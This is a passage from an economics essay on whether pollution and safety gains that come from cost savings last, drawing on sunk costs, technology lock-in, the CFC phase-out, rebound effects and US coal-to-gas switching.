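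The same reasoning applies to a factory that is considering a cleaner process. Say the equipment costs 10, going back to the old process later would cost 5, and the interest rate is 10 percent a year. If the yearly saving never changed, the factory would install the equipment at any saving above 1, which is the interest on 10. It would go back only if the cleaner process cost it more than 0.5 a year, the interest on 5. But suppose the saving will rise or fall by 1 next year, with equal chances, and then stay there:

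| | Installs if the yearly saving is above | Goes back if it is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving never changes | 1 | −0.5 |
| Saving moves by 1 next year | 1.83 | −1.33 |

At a saving of 1.5, buying now brings an expected profit of 15 − 10 = 5. If the manager waits a year, the saving has an even chance of rising to 2.5, which would bring a profit of 15. Otherwise the factory buys nothing. The expected profit from waiting is 7.5 next year, worth about 6.8 today, so the manager waits.

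Suppose the equipment is already in place and the cleaner process costs the factory 1 a year more than the old one. Going back now costs 5. Staying costs 1 this year, after which there is an even chance that the extra cost disappears or that the factory has to pay the 5 after all. The expected cost of staying is about 3.2 in today's money, so the manager stays. The original 10 is gone either way and doesn't affect the choice. The manager is putting off a payment that may prove unnecessary. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, notes that real firms also absorb operating losses for long periods before they close.

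Bystanders therefore stay protected after the saving has gone, but only for as long as the equipment lasts. A saving of 0.5 a year is enough to keep a working machine running. When the machine wears out, that saving is worth only 5 in total, so the factory won't spend 10 extra on another clean one. If machines last 20 years and factories bought them at different times, about one factory in twenty has to replace its machine each year, and the protection fades over two decades. Switching costs last longer when the actor has got rid of the harmful equipment altogether, as power companies have with retired coal plants.

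### Skills, suppliers and standards

A second mechanism can last after any single machine is replaced. As more firms use a method, more technicians learn it, more suppliers stock its parts, and engineers write standards around it. Economists call this increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a particular gauge when more of the lines it connects to use the same one.

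In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed how this can decide which technology wins. In a simple version, a clean process starts out cheaper by 3 for half of all factories, and a dirty process starts out cheaper by 3 for the other half. The factories choose one at a time, in random order, and each one that adopts a process makes it 0.1 cheaper for later factories.

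At first, each factory picks the process that suits it. But if the clean process happens to get more than 30 adopters ahead, it becomes cheaper even for factories suited to the dirty one. From then on, every factory chooses it and its lead keeps growing. With a lead of 100, the clean process is 7 cheaper even for the factories it suits least (10 from its popularity, minus 3), so a subsidy for the dirty process would have to exceed 7 to win back any of them. Arthur concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge a locked-in technology. Expectations can strengthen the effect, because factory owners may choose the clean process early if they think others will.

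### From profit to law: DuPont and the ozone layer

Firms that profit from a safer option can also lobby governments to require it. A law then protects bystanders even if the option stops being profitable for its users. The best-known example is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974, two chemists at the University of California suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had more than half of US production capacity.

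DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if research showed a serious threat, but it also fought regulation. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes the company's chair in 1975 calling the theory that CFCs deplete ozone "a science fiction tale". Consumers were less willing to wait, and Johnson Wax and other large companies dropped CFCs from their spray cans. The US government then banned most such uses. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that this left US producers with too many factories and poor profit margins, while European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

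At this stage nobody could save money by protecting the ozone layer. DuPont spent about $70 million on CFC substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), but the candidates were too toxic or too expensive. Customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs were legal. In the early 1980s, new reports lowered the predicted ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation, and DuPont stopped funding the research.

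Then, in 1985, British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The EPA had also settled a lawsuit from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, by agreeing to decide on domestic CFC rules by 1986. According to NRDC, the government knew that without a treaty, US firms would be the only ones barred from using CFCs.

In September 1986, DuPont came out in favour of a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. It said that neither the market nor regulation had given firms a reason to commercialise substitutes, and estimated that with the right incentives they could be on sale in about five years. The company also stood to gain. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and that few firms had the expertise to make them. But there would be no large market for them unless governments restricted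 CFCs. Customers had less reason to resist the higher price because the coolant was only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Falkner argues that the promise split the industry and moved the negotiations from reducing CFCs to eliminating them. In 1990, governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000. By 1991, DuPont had an interest in stricter rules, and its executives urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. In 1992, governments brought the date for most of these chemicals forward to 1996.

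### Profit or science?

DuPont always said that it followed the science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC division, told his children about the phase-out, and they thought it was fantastic. *Making of the Ozone Hole* (Abbotts, 1990) quotes him as saying, "I know I'm doing something that's important, and it felt good."

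Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had made its choice in 1986, when its managers already understood what substitutes could earn. If so, they had no need to discuss money in 1988. Falkner doubts that profit explains everything. The producers had fought regulation for more than a decade, and the treaty took away a profitable niche and forced them to spend heavily on substitutes. But he doesn't think science dictated the decision either. The 1988 report left some uncertainty, and DuPont could have defended the existing treaty, as most industries that used CFCs did.

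DuPont changed its position in 1986, after the ozone hole had made strict regulation much more likely. Poor margins on CFCs can't explain the timing, because they had been poor since the late 1970s. A change of mind about the science is also an unlikely explanation, because DuPont still said that current emissions posed no immediate danger and that the main scientific questions could take decades to resolve. The prospect of strict regulation made substitutes a promising business, and DuPont's stake in that business then helped to make the law stricter.

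The threat of law came before the profit, so this is not a pure case of a side-effect safety gain turning into law. It does show that a company that profits from a safer option can help entrench it. But the company that lobbied sold the safer option, and the buyers mostly resisted. A saving that benefits only users may not create such a lobby, because users can enjoy it without a law.

The rules also stayed in place when they stopped serving DuPont's interests. The company had hoped to sell electronics manufacturers a replacement for the solvent CFC-113, but the manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes to need no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992. Congress taxed the windfall that producers earned as CFCs became scarce, and it limited some of the substitutes DuPont was counting on.

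### The illegal CFC-11

In 2018, evidence emerged that firms were violating the treaty by making the banned chemical, which was still cheaper for them. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the estimated rise, but the most likely explanation was new, unreported production.

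The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then obtained evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Traders told the group that CFC-11 was cheaper and worked better (*New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*). One company said it was $150 a tonne cheaper than HCFC-141b, a legal substitute. According to Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* (2018), the group suspected that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized firms had switched after supplies of HCFC-141b fell and officials failed to enforce the ban.

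The decision rule predicts this outcome when the safer option costs more, the penalties are weak and going back is easy. An international ban and years of legal alternatives had not made it hard for these firms to go back.

Treaty members called for immediate action, and China announced new inspections and enforcement. NOAA, the US agency that runs one of the monitoring networks, reports in *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* that global emissions fell by 26 percent between 2018 and 2019, to about their pre-2012 level. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) conclude in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that the world seems to have avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because of the timely reporting and China's response. But they estimate that products and stocks in eastern China held up to 112,000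 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, which can still leak out.

The treaty held because scientists could detect the cheating from remote measuring stations and the Chinese government was willing to act on their findings, not because the firms had become committed to the safer chemical. A ban on something harder to measure might have failed without anyone noticing.

### Companies that sue to keep a rule

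Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. The US government has since begun to restrict HFCs too, under a 2020 law with broad industry support. Courthouse News reported that one trade group had joined 35 other industry and environmental organisations in petitioning the EPA to phase down HFCs.

In May 2026, the Trump administration's EPA relaxed some of the deadlines. *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) describes a backlash from US manufacturers over the changes for grocery refrigerators. Trade groups challenged the rule in court, and one that represents distributors called the new deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). By August, industry groups were asking the court to fast-track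 the case, arguing that the delay harms manufacturers who have already invested to comply (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*).

These companies are defending a rule that cost them money, because their competitors would benefit if it went away. This political mechanism has limits, since the companies' opposition didn't stop the EPA from issuing the new rule. Firms also have different interests. McKenna (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* that Alta Refrigeration, a manufacturer in Georgia, is suing because it thinks the EPA didn't relax the rules enough.

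### Locking in the wrong thing

None of these mechanisms favours safety as such. In Arthur's model, a dirty process wins as easily as a clean one if it gets ahead early. Sunk costs also protect existing equipment, safe or not. When DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, US carmakers pointed out that 140 million cars had air conditioners that used them. The US government asked DuPont to continue for another year.

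Lobbying can also delay the move from a second-best option to a better one. DuPont had invested in HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, and it argued against an early ban on HCFCs. In 1992, producers and users of HCFCs helped win a phase-out date of 2020, with exemptions for essential uses.

Hydrocarbons such as propane and butane were already an alternative to both HCFCs and HFCs in refrigerators. Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to use them, and by 1996 they cooled 90 percent of new household refrigerators in Germany. They made no headway in the United States, where health and safety regulations kept them out and manufacturers had already committed to HFCs. More recently, Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in newer coolants. It sought the EPA's help in promoting them and holding back more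 environmentally friendly ones, according to The Intercept (2018).

So lock-in helps bystanders most when it preserves the safest option they are likely to get. If a safer one appears later, the same investments and lobbies may delay its adoption.

A firm can be locked into owning safer equipment and still not use it. For example, a factory can leave a scrubber installed but switch it off to save electricity. Dixit's model assumes that a firm that keeps its equipment also runs it, but the foam makers could save money by using CFC-11 instead of the legal HCFC-141b. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* reports that one factory made its foam with CFC-11 and kept a stockpile of HCFC-141b "just for show" during inspections.

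## The view that cheaper, safer methods get used more

An actor can keep using a safer method permanently and still end up doing more harm, because each use is cheaper and people do more of something when it gets cheaper. So the method's durability is weak evidence that the protection will last.

### How much extra use cancels the gain

Suppose a new method cuts harm per use by a share $x$, and people then use it $g$ times as much as the old one. Total harm becomes $(1-x)g$ times its old level, so it stays the same when

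$$g = \frac{1}{1-x}$$

If a safer method cuts the harm per use by 60 percent, total harm returns to its old level once use grows to 2.5 times what it was. After a 20 percent cut, use only has to grow to 1.25 times its old level, and after a 90 percent cut, to 10 times.

How much use really grows depends on what economists call the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when its cost falls by 1 percent. Say the cost per use falls by the same share $x$ as the harm, as it might if both come from burning fuel. With a constant elasticity $e$, use grows by a factor of $(1-x)^{-e}$, and total harm becomes $(1-x)^{1-e}$ of its old level. This is what happens to 100 units of harm after a 60 percent cut:

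| Elasticity | Growth in use | Total harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.10 times | 44 |
| 0.4 | 1.44 times | 58 |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 3.95 times | 158 |

So total harm rises only if the elasticity is above 1, and the elasticity must be higher still when the cost falls by less than the harm. If the cost falls by only 20 percent, an elasticity of 2 raises use by 56 percent, far short of the 150 percent needed.

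### Jevons on coal

The British economist William Stanley Jevons thought that coal had passed this break-even point. He feared that Britain would run out of cheap coal, and argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient engines would make this happen sooner. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run. As Jevons put it, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". By 1859, engineers had raised the work an engine did per bushel of coal about tenfold, and people were using engines to drain mines, supply towns with water and drive factories.

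In his most striking example, Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they needed per ton of iron to less than a third, and their total coal consumption then rose tenfold. These figures imply that iron output grew more than thirtyfold, when a tripling would have roughly cancelled the saving.

Cheaper smelting can't explain all of that growth. Railways were spreading at the time, for example, and would have needed a great deal of iron anyway. Jevons couldn't observe what would have happened in Scotland without the new furnaces, and the same problem still makes the effect hard to measure across a whole economy.

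### What economists have measured since

Economists express rebound as the percentage of an expected saving that people's responses cancel. If a new air conditioner should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year, but those responses add 1 back, the rebound is 10 percent. At 100 percent, efficiency saves nothing. Rebound above 100 percent is called backfire, which is what Jevons predicted.

The more rigorous studies of driving and household electricity in rich countries, selected by Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, imply a direct rebound (extra use of the improved product itself) of 5 to 40 percent. Most estimates are between 5 and 25 percent. *The rebound effect in road transport*, an OECD paper, pools 76 studies and finds an average rebound of 12 percent in the short run and 32 percent in the long run. Over a longer period, people have time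 to change their cars, jobs and homes.

These numbers are far below 100 partly because a trip takes time as well as fuel, and a more efficient engine doesn't save the driver any time. People also want only a limited amount of many of the things that energy provides. When researchers gave households more efficient washing machines, the amount of washing barely responded to the lower running cost (an elasticity of 0.06).

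People may spend the money they save on something else that uses energy, such as a flight. Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates*, pooled 1,118 household estimates from 43 studies and found that the total rebound offsets about 41 to 52 percent of the expected energy saving on average. Gillingham and his co-authors had estimated 20 to 40 percent. On either estimate, roughly half or more of the expected saving remains.

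The effect on a whole economy is much less certain, because efficiency also affects energy prices and economic growth. When American drivers burn less oil, the world price falls and other people burn more. This can't cancel the whole saving, since the price stays down only if total demand has fallen. Efficiency can also make the economy grow, and a larger economy needs more energy, an effect that has no such limit. Gillingham and colleagues guess that the total rebound seldom exceeds 60 percent, of which growth contributes only 5 points, but they call this a subjective assessment.

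Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, are more pessimistic. They reviewed 33 studies and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. The 21 studies that simulate an economy on a computer give an average rebound of 58 percent, but their results range from about 12 percent to over 200 percent when the modellers vary their assumptions. Much depends on how easily firms can replace labour and machinery with energy, which nobody knows well. Models can produce backfire (rebound above 100 percent) if they treat energy as a perfect substitute for other inputs, but they produce no rebound if firms must use all inputs in fixed proportions. For industry, the UK energy department's *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (DESNZ, 2026) gives a range from 1 percent to over 200 percent and attributes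 most of the spread to method.

Some recent work relies on historical statistics instead. In *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, Santetti (2025) estimates a rebound close to 100 percent for the United States, with the energy savings gone within three years. An earlier American study got the same figure after four years. In this kind of analysis, an efficiency improvement is roughly any drop in energy use that prices and economic activity don't explain. A mild winter could also cause such a drop, and the recovery in energy use the next year would look like rebound. In the encyclopedia entry *The rebound effect*, Stern (2025) says more research is needed to confirm or refute the estimates near 100 percent. That seems right, and until then the household figures are the safer guide, although they leave out part of the effect.

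Energy use is also only a proxy for harm. In one model that Brockway and colleagues review, household efficiency gains had an energy rebound of about 40 percent but a carbon rebound of over 100 percent. Total energy use fell but emissions rose, because the electricity that households saved was low in carbon.

Gillingham and his co-authors consider rebound beneficial in most cases because people value the extra travel and cooling. Bystanders who breathe the exhaust from that travel don't share the benefit.

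### The miners' safety lamp

Coal miners once worked by naked flames, which could ignite firedamp, the methane that seeps out of coal. In 1812, an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. Three years later, the chemist Humphry Davy discovered that a flame inside a cylinder of wire gauze would give light without igniting the gas outside, because the gauze absorbed the heat. The engineer George Stephenson developed his own lamp at about the same time.

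James (2015) writes in *Safety Underground* that the lamps saved lives and also let owners mine deeper seams, which contained more firedamp. So even an owner who cared nothing for miners would have had a reason to buy the lamps.

In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829), John Buddle, a mining engineer from the north-east, told a House of Lords committee that the lamp had reduced explosions of the kind he had described. But the loss of life had stayed "nearly about the same" over the previous 34 years, and miners had had the lamp for a little under half of that time. Buddle's explanation was that owners were now working mines because they had the lamp.

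James reports that deaths per million tons of coal in the north-east rose steeply until 1815 and then fell just as steeply. Total deaths could still have stayed level during that fall if output grew, because the extra mining would have cancelled the gain in safety per ton.

Others had different explanations for the continuing deaths. Scientific American's nineteenth-century article *English Mine Explosions* reported that explosions had greatly increased since the lamp's introduction, and blamed ignorant and careless miners. According to Hansard, the MP Thomas Burt told the Commons in 1886 that a royal commission's experiments had found the Davy lamp "utterly unsafe" in air moving faster than six feet per second. Better ventilation could therefore make an old lamp more dangerous. The Pitt Rivers Museum notes that explosions were already increasing in the late eighteenth century because miners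 were digging deeper, so owners would probably have opened some of the deep seams even without the lamp.

Only Buddle's explanation describes a rebound. If the lamps failed in a draught, harm per ton had fallen by less than people hoped. Nobody seems to have separated these causes for the early decades, so the lamp is a plausible but unproven example of a large rebound.

Better figures exist for 1850 to 1900, the period Murray and Silvestre examine in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*. Accidents killed 169 French coal miners in 1885 and about as many at the turn of the century, although the workforce had grown by two-thirds. French output rose from 18 million tonnes in 1885 to 33 million in 1903. By the break-even formula, growth of that size cancels a 45 percent cut in deaths per tonne, which is roughly what happened. But an industrialising country would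 have wanted more coal even if mining had been no safer, so most of the growth may not have been rebound.

Historians disagree about why mining became safer. Oliver MacDonagh credited government inspectors. Murray and Silvestre give more credit to improved lamps, ventilation and explosives, because in Britain the large drop in explosion deaths came about two decades after the 1872 law that strengthened inspection. In their French and German data, deaths from firedamp explosions were lower when mines had more ventilation fans, while inspection laws had less consistent effects.

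### Peltzman on car safety

A safety device can also encourage people to take more risk with each use. In the late 1960s, the US government began to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other protection in new cars. Engineering studies implied that without these devices, annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher. The economist Sam Peltzman disputed this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He used data from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and found that actual deaths were no lower than predicted.

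Peltzman argued that drivers who expect to survive a crash have less reason to avoid one, so they drive faster or less carefully. Suppose a device cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20 percent. If crashes then became 25 percent more common, the driver's overall risk of death would return to its old level, but pedestrians, whom the device doesn't protect, would be hit 25 percent more often. Peltzman's national figures over time suggested fewer deaths inside cars and more among pedestrians, though his comparison between states did not.

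Later researchers found a much smaller effect than Peltzman had. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found some sign of riskier driving, but the safety devices saved far more lives than the riskier driving took. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat belt laws and found that wearing belts reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Peltzman had to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and a modest error in that prediction could hide a real benefit.

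### When to expect a large rebound

Rebound is largest when demand responds strongly to cost and the saving is a big part of that cost. In a Mexican programme that helped households replace old appliances, electricity use fell by 7 percent in homes that got a new refrigerator but rose in those that got a new air conditioner. A refrigerator runs all day whatever it costs, but a family may use an air conditioner more when it is cheaper to run. Lower running costs may not explain the whole difference, though, because the new air conditioners may also have been quieter and the programme gave people money. For measures that save materials, DESNZ reports rebounds of up to 77 percent in industries such as carmaking, where buyers are sensitive to price, and often around 10 percent for cement or steel. The 77 percent figure comes from economy-wide studies, so some of that gap may be due to method.

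Rebound can also be large when the harm was the main limit on use. If a coal seam was too gassy to work with a naked flame, nobody had died mining it, so every death there after the safety lamp arrived was an extra one. Seat belts are different because fear of dying is only one limit on how fast people drive. Speeding fines and traffic also slow them down.

When the harm falls on outsiders, it limits use only if a law, a norm or the fear of a backlash makes the actor take it into account. A safer method can loosen that limit, which is why some people worry that precise weapons make wars easier to start. Whether total harm can grow with use also depends on whether the limit applies to the total or to each unit of output. Suppose a factory releases 100 kilograms of waste a year, the most its town allows, and a new process halves the waste per tonne of product. The factory can double its output,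 but the river still gets no more than 100 kilograms. If the town had limited only the waste per tonne, the factory could triple its output and release 150 kilograms.

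## When the price changes: emissions from power and gas

Fuel prices change often, and power companies report how much of each fuel they burn, so electricity is an unusually good place to see whether a safety gain that was a side effect of saving money lasts when the saving shrinks.

### How cheap gas replaced coal

In the late 2000s, American drillers learned to extract natural gas cheaply from shale by drilling sideways through the rock and fracturing it with high-pressure water. The average price of gas at Henry Hub, the Louisiana pipeline junction used as the national benchmark, fell from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012. A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity and a coal plant about 1 tonne, so power companies that switched from coal to gas to save money also cut their emissions.

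Coal supplied about half of US electricity in 2007 but only 16 percent in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025). Gas's share rose from about a fifth to 42 percent. The power sector's carbon dioxide emissions fell by roughly 40 percent between 2005 and 2024. For the years up to 2019, the EIA attributed more than half of the reduction from changes in the fuel mix to the switch to gas, and the rest to carbon-free sources. The climate benefit was somewhat smaller because natural gas is mostly methane, a potent greenhouse gas, and some of it leaks before it reaches a power plant.

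Grid operators generally call on the plants with the lowest running costs first. Suppose a gas plant burns 7 million Btu for each megawatt-hour and a coal plant burns 10.5 million. Gas averaged $2.19 per million Btu in 2024 and $3.53 in 2025, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) and its predecessor. At those prices, the saving from using gas looks like this:

| Per megawatt-hour | Gas at $2.19 | Gas at $3.53 |
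| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel for the gas plant | $15.33 | $24.71 |
| Saving over a plant that pays $2.50 for coal | $10.92 | $1.54 |
| Saving over a plant that pays $2.00 for coal | $5.67 | −$3.71 |

At the higher gas price, the plant with cheap coal runs before the gas plant, while the other coal plant still runs after it. In practice, delivery also adds to the cost of gas, so more coal plants would benefit than the table implies. As long as both kinds of plant are available, the switching cost $k$ is close to zero and the grid can return to coal within a day.

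### Coal's return

In 2021, the price of gas nearly doubled from its low in 2020. Coal generation rose by about 16 percent, its first annual increase since 2014, and the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 7 percent. The economy was also recovering from the pandemic, but total electricity generation grew by only about 3 percent, so most of the added coal generation replaced gas.

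It happened again in 2025, when coal generation rose by 13 percent and the power sector's greenhouse gas emissions rose by 3.8 percent, according to estimates by Rhodium Group, a research firm that tracks US emissions. National emissions rose by 2.4 percent after two years of decline. The firm says the main reason for the extra coal was higher gas prices, which it attributes to a cold winter and growing exports of liquefied gas. Electricity demand also grew, so some of the extra coal power would have been useful even if gas had stayed cheap.

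Then gas got cheaper for power plants. In its November outlook, the EIA reported that power companies burned less coal than a year earlier in eight of the first ten months of 2026. It expects national coal consumption to fall by 7 percent over the year, to 419 million short tons, which is still slightly more than in 2024. The agency attributes the decline to new wind and solar capacity and to a 9 percent drop in the price power plants paid for gas in the second and third quarters. Some of the unburned coal is going abroad, since exports are on course to rise by 11 percent.

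Asia, by contrast, lost much of its liquefied gas supply in 2026 because of the war in Iran. *Natural gas prices in Texas plunge deep into negative territory* (Ma, 2026) reports that Thailand ordered its coal plants to run at full capacity and that utilities in Bangladesh burned more coal. Asian countries had also gone back to coal in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

This evidence supports the view that the protection ends when the saving does. A price difference had given people some protection from smoke and a warmer climate, and they lost part of it within months when the difference narrowed.

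### Plants that ran more and plants that had closed

But most of the decline in coal generation lasted. According to Rhodium Group, coal generation in 2025 was still 64 percent below its 2007 peak. It rose from about 32 percent of that peak in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025, so the price reversal undid only about 6 percent of the earlier fall.

Higher gas prices can make an existing coal plant run for more hours, but they can't easily bring back a demolished one. Gas would have to stay expensive for decades to justify building a new coal plant. In 2022, gas averaged more than $6, far above its 2021 price, and coal generation still fell by about 7 percent. Companies had closed more plants by then, and the remaining ones had low coal stocks and trouble getting deliveries by rail. Sunk costs and closures therefore explain much of the durability here, as the lock-in view predicts.

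If the gain depends on coal plants closing, delaying those closures makes it more fragile. Owners retired only 2.5 gigawatts of coal capacity in the first 11 months of 2025, compared with 4.5 gigawatts in 2024 and an average of nearly 9 a year since 2020. Rhodium Group says this is because utilities wanted the plants to meet rising demand and the federal Department of Energy ordered some to stay open. The department issued one early order in May 2025 to keep the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan open, about a week before it was due to close.

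According to Rhodium Group, the orders contributed only modestly to coal generation in 2025. Rising demand may matter more. Jaffe (2026), in *Soaring U.S. electricity demand boosts gas-fired generation and revives coal-fired plants*, reports that electricity use grew by an average of 0.1 percent a year between 2005 and 2019 but has grown by 1.7 percent a year since 2020. Much of the recent growth comes from commercial customers, including data centres. A utility that expects a new data centre nearby has a reason to keep an old coal plant even if it rarely runs, and can then use the plant whenever gas becomes expensive.

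Owners still plan to retire 13 gigawatts of coal capacity by the end of 2027, according to the EIA. They have postponed retirements before, and the government could order more plants to stay open.

### Cheaper trains and cleaner coal

Coal plants also emit sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. In 1990, Congress capped total sulphur emissions from power plants and let companies trade permits under the cap, starting in 1995. Emissions had begun to fall years before this programme, though economists often cite it as a success for environmental markets.

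*The declining trend in sulfur dioxide emissions* (Ellerman and Montero, 1998) found that emissions fell between 1985 and 1993 mainly because rail freight became cheaper, and that the new law contributed little. Coal from the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, contains little sulphur, but transport could make up to 80 percent of its delivered price. After Congress deregulated the railways in 1980, freight rates fell, and Midwestern plants that had burned high-sulphur coal found western coal worth buying. Some companies may have switched early because they expected the cap, but that can't explain a decline that began five years before the law passed.

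This safety gain was purely a side effect, since neither the railways nor the deregulators were trying to prevent acid rain. It also made the law cheaper to obey. *Sulfur Dioxide Control* (Carlson and colleagues, 2000) estimates that, for plants that cut sulphur by changing coal, technical change and cheaper low-sulphur coal had more than halved the marginal cost of cutting it since 1985. *An interim evaluation of sulfur dioxide emissions trading* (1998) reports that the programme more than met its early goals, on time and at a lower cost than expected. Companies had invested too much in compliance because they had misjudged the cost.

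Emissions were already falling, but the cap limited them even if low-sulphur coal lost its price advantage. Suppose that coal saves a plant $1 per megawatt-hour, and then higher freight rates add $3 to its cost. Without a cap, the plant goes back to high-sulphur coal. Under a cap, the plants that want to go back need more permits than exist, so the permit price rises until enough of them stay with the cleaner coal. Total emissions stay under the limit, except when companies use permits saved from earlier years. If freight instead gets cheaper while the cap is binding, companies save money but don't have to emit any less.

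Later rules cut emissions much more than cheap freight had. Power plants emitted nearly 16 million short tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990, about 10 million in 2005 and less than 1 million in 2020. Some of the later decline came from burning less coal, but much of it came from scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a plant's exhaust. A scrubber is expensive to install and uses some of the plant's electricity, so few owners would have bought one without the rules.

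Self-interest produced the early reduction in sulphur without anyone having to argue for it. The law then protected that reduction against a change in freight rates and extended it through measures that would not have paid for themselves.

### Methane that companies could sell

Self-interest should be enough to make gas companies fix methane leaks, because a company that repairs a leaking valve has more gas to sell.

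The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* that oil and gas operations emit about 81 million tonnes of methane a year. The IEA estimates that companies could still avoid nearly 30 million tonnes of this, or more than a third, from upstream operations alone, such as wells and processing sites. They could do so at no net cost, because the gas saved would be worth more at average 2025 prices than the equipment and labour needed to save it.

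The IEA's *Making a business case for methane abatement* lists several reasons why companies haven't adopted these measures, even if they pay for themselves. Some firms underestimate their leaks or don't know how to fix them, and others have the capital but prefer higher-profile projects. Sometimes the company that owns the equipment doesn't own the gas, so it pays for the repair while another company benefits. Some sites have no practical use for the gas they could capture.

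This resembles the dispute over the Porter hypothesis. The first few reasons describe savings that firms have overlooked, as Porter and van der Linde would expect. The others suggest that the saving is smaller than it looks or belongs to someone else, which is closer to the critics' position. A global estimate based on average prices can't fully separate these two explanations. But the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that the cheapest opportunities are typically at sites with large leaks and access to gas markets, so a company without a pipeline may be right to ignore the average.

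Norway has done much more to cut emissions than the savings alone would justify. It banned flaring (burning off unwanted gas) in 1971, except in emergencies, and has taxed flaring and venting since 2015. The IEA calculates that emissions from oil and gas would fall by more than 90 percent if every country matched Norway's methane per unit of output. Norway can also sell its gas to nearby European customers, so the law is only part of the reason for its low emissions. In Kazakhstan, where regulation has been in place for years, flaring has fallen by 87 percent since 2012, according to *The World Bank 2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report Shows a Rise* (Patti, 2026).

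Worldwide, the methane that escapes per unit of oil and gas produced has fallen by around 10 percent since 2019, but growing production has cancelled out the improvement. The World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026) records that flaring rose for the third year in a row in 2025, to 167 billion cubic metres. Patti puts the market value of that gas at $54 billion, and the cost of the equipment to end routine flaring at $70 billion to $100 billion. Much of the gas is in places where nobody can buy it, so the equipment is a worse investment than these figures suggest.

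### When gas is worth less than nothing

In the Permian Basin of West Texas and New Mexico, capturing gas can cost producers money instead of saving it. Drillers there mainly want oil, but gas comes up with it, and the pipelines often can't carry all the gas. Producers then have to pay someone to take it. EnergyNow's *US Natgas Prices at Waha Turn Positive for First Time Since February* (2026) reports that the daily price at Waha, the local trading hub, had been negative 99 times in 2026 by June, compared with 39 times in all of 2025. At one point it stayed below zero for a record 90 days in a row.

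Imagine a repair that costs $1,000 and would keep 500 million Btu of gas from escaping. The average Waha price in each period determines whether it is worthwhile:

| Period | Price per million Btu | Value of the gas | Gain from the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–2025 | $2.88 | $1,440 | $440 |
| 2025 | $1.15 | $575 | −$425 |
| 2026, to June | −$2.19 | −$1,095 | −$2,095 |

In the last row, the company would lose money even if the repair were free, because it would have to pay to get rid of the gas it had saved.

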